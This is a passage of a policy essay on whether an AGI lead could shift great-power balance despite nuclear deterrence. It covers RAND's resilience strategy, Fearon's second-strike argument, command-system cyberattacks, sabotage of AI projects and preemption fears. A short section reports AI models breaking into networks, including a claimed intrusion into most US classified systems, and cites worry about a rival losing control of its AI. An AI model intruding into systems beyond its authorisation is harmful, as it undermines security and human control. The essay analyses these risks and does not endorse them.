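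The alternative is to make falling behind less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than aim to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

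Resilience lowers the ratio by giving a state more time before a shift does it serious harm. Suppose a rival gains its advantage in ten months, and the weaker state needs 5.8 years to notice and find allies. If well-protected data centres, spare communications and dispersed forces let the weaker state hold out for another five years, the ratio falls from 7.2 to 1.0.

An advantage of the strategy is that one country can begin it alone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, but combines it with mutual restraint, which needs the rival's agreement. Resilience is also useful whoever is ahead, so a government can pay for it without first predicting who will lead. However, the government must build the protection before the shift begins, and a country that has stopped trying to keep pace may struggle to counter weapons that improve every few months.

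## Testing nuclear deterrence theory: whether speed matters at all

A state with nuclear weapons may not need to find allies or match its rival's growth. If enough of its weapons would survive any attack, it can destroy some of its rival's cities however rich the rival becomes. Nuclear deterrence theory therefore predicts that fast economic growth gives a state little extra power to conquer a nuclear rival. Speed still matters in a narrower way, because a state that learned to find or disable its rival's weapons faster than the rival could protect them might get a chance to attack.

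### Fearon's argument

James Fearon defends the theory in a chapter of the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. His argument has four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon takes this point from Thomas Schelling and thinks it matters more than the size of the explosions.
2. To escape that threat, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.
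3. AGI is unlikely to make either possible against a state that has taken care to protect its forces.
4. So even very fast growth would give a state little power to invade a nuclear rival, or to coerce it over its vital interests.

Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one.

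Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, uses North Korea as his main example. The country has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength. Two equal economies would need 23 years to become that unequal with a growth gap of 30% a year. Yet the two allies' economic advantage has not let them remove the North Korean government or end its weapons programme.

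North Korea is an imperfect test of the theory, though, because nobody invaded it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear detonation in 2006. China had fought on its side in that war, and Fearon notes that Seoul is within easy reach of the North's conventional missiles. The example shows that enormous wealth does not guarantee obedience from other countries, but it does not show how much of North Korea's safety comes from its nuclear weapons.

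Fearon also argues that AI would strengthen armies slowly, because even a brilliant new weapon needs factories and trained forces. Building and training involve thousands of decisions, which people with different interests dispute. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country makes its arms industry far more efficient, which depends more on its government and society than on its AI. This argument is separate from the one about nuclear weapons, because if robots greatly sped up production and training, an AI lead would strengthen an army sooner, but that army would still face nuclear retaliation if it invaded.

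### Small arsenals

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time. One missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success. He cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

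The difficulty depends heavily on the number of targets. The next table assumes that the attacker is equally likely to destroy each one, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Targets | All destroyed, at 95% each | All destroyed, at 99% each | All destroyed, at 99.9% each | Prize needed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 117 |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% | 670 |
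| 300 | Almost never | 5% | 74% | 19,600 |

The last column uses a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025):

> prize needed = (cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Here the attacker loses 10 units by attacking and 1,000 from retaliation. Attacking ten targets would be worth the risk if the prize were worth about an eighth of the damage from retaliation. With 300 targets, the prize would have to be worth almost 20 times that damage.

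Fearon's third step is therefore much more likely to hold for Russia or the United States than for a state with few launchers. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and usually has only one on patrol. Missile defence also works best against small arsenals. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Fearon replies that a state facing good missile defences could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or use undersea drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worries about American defences.

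The formula counts any retaliation as a complete failure, which not everyone accepts. Many academics hold that if even 10% of Russia's weapons got through, the damage would make victory meaningless, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that assumption is right, AI could increase a state's power by improving its first strike, even if some enemy weapons would always survive.

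### Attacks on command systems

The table also assumes that an attacker has to deal with each weapon separately. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, even in a large arsenal.

Nuclear states have prepared for attacks that cut off their leaders. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. Cutting off a country's leaders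 might therefore not prevent retaliation, and could even trigger it.

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI has become very good at breaking into computer networks, including the undefended simulated one that two OpenAI models took over. According to Statement's *Claude Mythos Reportedly Broke Into Nearly All US Classified Systems*, Senator Mark Warner said in June that the director of the National Security Agency had told him Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 needed only hours to get into nearly every classified American system.

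Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and he did not mention nuclear command. A classified network may connect thousands of offices, while Fearon expects states to isolate their nuclear systems physically and check orders against printed codes. An attacker would also have to keep its access secret until the day of the attack, and could not test its software on the real system without appearing to start a war. Still, if the account is accurate, it is a good reason to doubt any government that calls its networks secure without having tested them against attacks by a comparable model.

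In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI could make a disarming strike possible, but considers it unlikely that hackers could take over an early-warning system outright. He expects AI to help an attacker confuse the system, delay it or make officers doubt it. A ten-minute delay could matter because, by his estimate, a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could travel 2,000 km in that time.

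Doubt can also restrain an attacker. Fearon points out that a general who suspects an enemy has got into his networks will hesitate to start any complicated operation. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite danger, a state entering a confrontation without knowing its systems are already compromised. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates depends on whether leaders suspect the intrusion.

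### Could an AI lead break the balance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) disagree with Fearon about what AI could do. They argue that it could give a state "subnuclear dominance", the ability to overpower its rivals in most ways while their nuclear weapons still worked, for instance by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure with a cyberweapon. An even greater advantage, a "strategic monopoly", would let the state escape nuclear retaliation altogether, perhaps by locating submarines throughout the oceans, tracking every mobile launcher or building a nearly perfect missile defence. They compare a state with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

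Fearon objects that if we may imagine any capability that physics allows, no policy could protect against all of them. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among our five worst problems. Hendrycks and his co-authors list possible weapons without showing that any would work. But their central claim, that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, does not depend on any one weapon.

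Pimpale thinks cost has prevented disarming strikes more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can never afford to keep up. AI could reverse this by automating the engineers' work. In his example, interceptors cost only $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million.

That example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own evidence. Research and administration account for 49% to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold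 fall would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing.

However, his argument exposes a gap in Fearon's, because a fast-growing state could afford an inefficient defence. Suppose two states begin with equal military budgets and interceptors cost ten times as much as missiles. The faster-growing state can match every missile with an interceptor once its budget is ten times larger. That takes 77 years at a growth differential of 3% a year, but less than eight at 30%. Fearon's conclusion about wealth therefore holds only while the poorer state has cheap ways to get around the richer one's defences. The poorer state probably does have them, since smuggling a bomb costs far less than guarding every port and coastline.

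### Sabotage and the RAND reply

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project rather than wait for that state to gain a strategic monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. They think this situation already exists and want governments to stabilise it by agreeing on steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

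Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, replied for RAND within days. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could use it to block the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hurry.
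- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, while this scheme depends on a constant threat to strike first.

The first objection is strong against missile strikes but weaker against covert sabotage, which might need only one intrusion into an important project. Fearon's argument also removes part of the motive for sabotage, because a state that trusts its second strike can let a rival build better AI without risking conquest. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, and a second strike offers no protection against that.

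Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so no one would gain complete dominance at any single moment. If he is right, deterrence would be easier to maintain. But this is a forecast of slow change, so it is not evidence that deterrence would survive fast change.

### How long repairs take

Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. The period of danger can be written as:

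> window = time to notice the threat + time to repair − time the attacker needs to deploy its new method

The times for noticing and deployment run from the attacker's breakthrough. All the times in this table are invented except the 11 years for a new submarine.

| Attacker's new method | Deploy | Notice | Repair | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors across an ocean | 6 years | 1 year | 3 years, for decoys and new patrol routes | None |
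| Software that finds mobile launchers in existing satellite images | 3 months | 1 year | 6 months, for netting and decoys | 15 months |
| Software that finds submarines in existing sensor data | 3 months | 1 year | 11 years, for new submarines | Almost 12 years |

Software is the more dangerous route because a rival may see no sign of it. Pruet and colleagues imagine faster undersea sensing, which would give more warning if it required new sensors across whole oceans. The 11-year figure comes from *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which notes that the United States formally began building its first *Columbia*-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. A state facing that delay would have to rely on quicker remedies. Fearon mentions a suggestion that the great powers could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai,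 where enemy navies could not follow.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their second strikes, and that AI will end this. Cold War history only partly supports the claim about the past. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The United States did not attack, just as it had not during its nuclear monopoly. Tracking submarines was not enough to prevent retaliation, because the United States would also have had to destroy the Soviet Union's other nuclear weapons.

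The steps a state takes to restore its second-strike capability can make nuclear war more likely. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to launch.

### Attacks that start from a belief

Karl Mueller argues that deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on what AI could actually do. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues apply his point to disarming strikes. They argue that a state might attack because it fears a rival will soon be capable of such a strike, even if the strike is not technically feasible.

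The formula for a first strike assumed that the attacker loses nothing by waiting, so it left out the risk that the rival strikes first. Suppose a state expects to lose 1,000 units if its rival strikes first. If its own first strike has a 90% chance of success, attacking has an expected loss of 110 units, so it should attack if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is above 11%, even if it would gain no prize by winning. If its own strike has only a 10% chance of success, the expected loss is 910 units, and it should attack only if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is above 91%.

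A state that has fallen behind in AI is more likely to be in the second position. It therefore has little reason to start a nuclear war, but it may try something smaller, such as sabotaging a data centre. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might accept retaliation in kind, because the leader has more to lose from the exchange. The lagging state may also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

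Horowitz thinks states that trust their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. He also expects people to overrate a military technology when it is new and underrate it later. If so, leaders could be most afraid of a disarming strike, and most willing to trust AI to warn them of one, while the technology is still unreliable. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a human involved requires.

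Frightened leaders attack only if they also believe that fighting is better than waiting. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that believed this. He also suggests that Chinese leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, then copy what they could and try to use it better. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate because they need investors.

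### Which kinds of power can still shift quickly

| Kind of power | Over a state with a secure second strike | Over a state without nuclear protection |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Very limited, except for marginal territory | Open once AI has reached weapons and trained forces |
| Coercion | Limited to lesser issues and small or deniable attacks | Open, and fastest through cyber operations |
| Wealth | Open | Open |

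Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its interests abroad. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival does not consider vital. For example, he says better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The safety of American allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, depends on whether the United States would risk nuclear war to defend them.

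More than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state with much better AI could gain influence over many of them without fighting. It could offer them cheap AI services and investment, or threaten to withdraw both. Its nuclear rivals could do little to stop this, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's trade would be hard to believe.

They could not easily stop it from growing richer either. If two nuclear powers began with equal economies and one gained on the other by 30% a year, the slower one's GDP would fall to 27% of its rival's, the median for past great powers, in a little over four years, even if it lost no territory.
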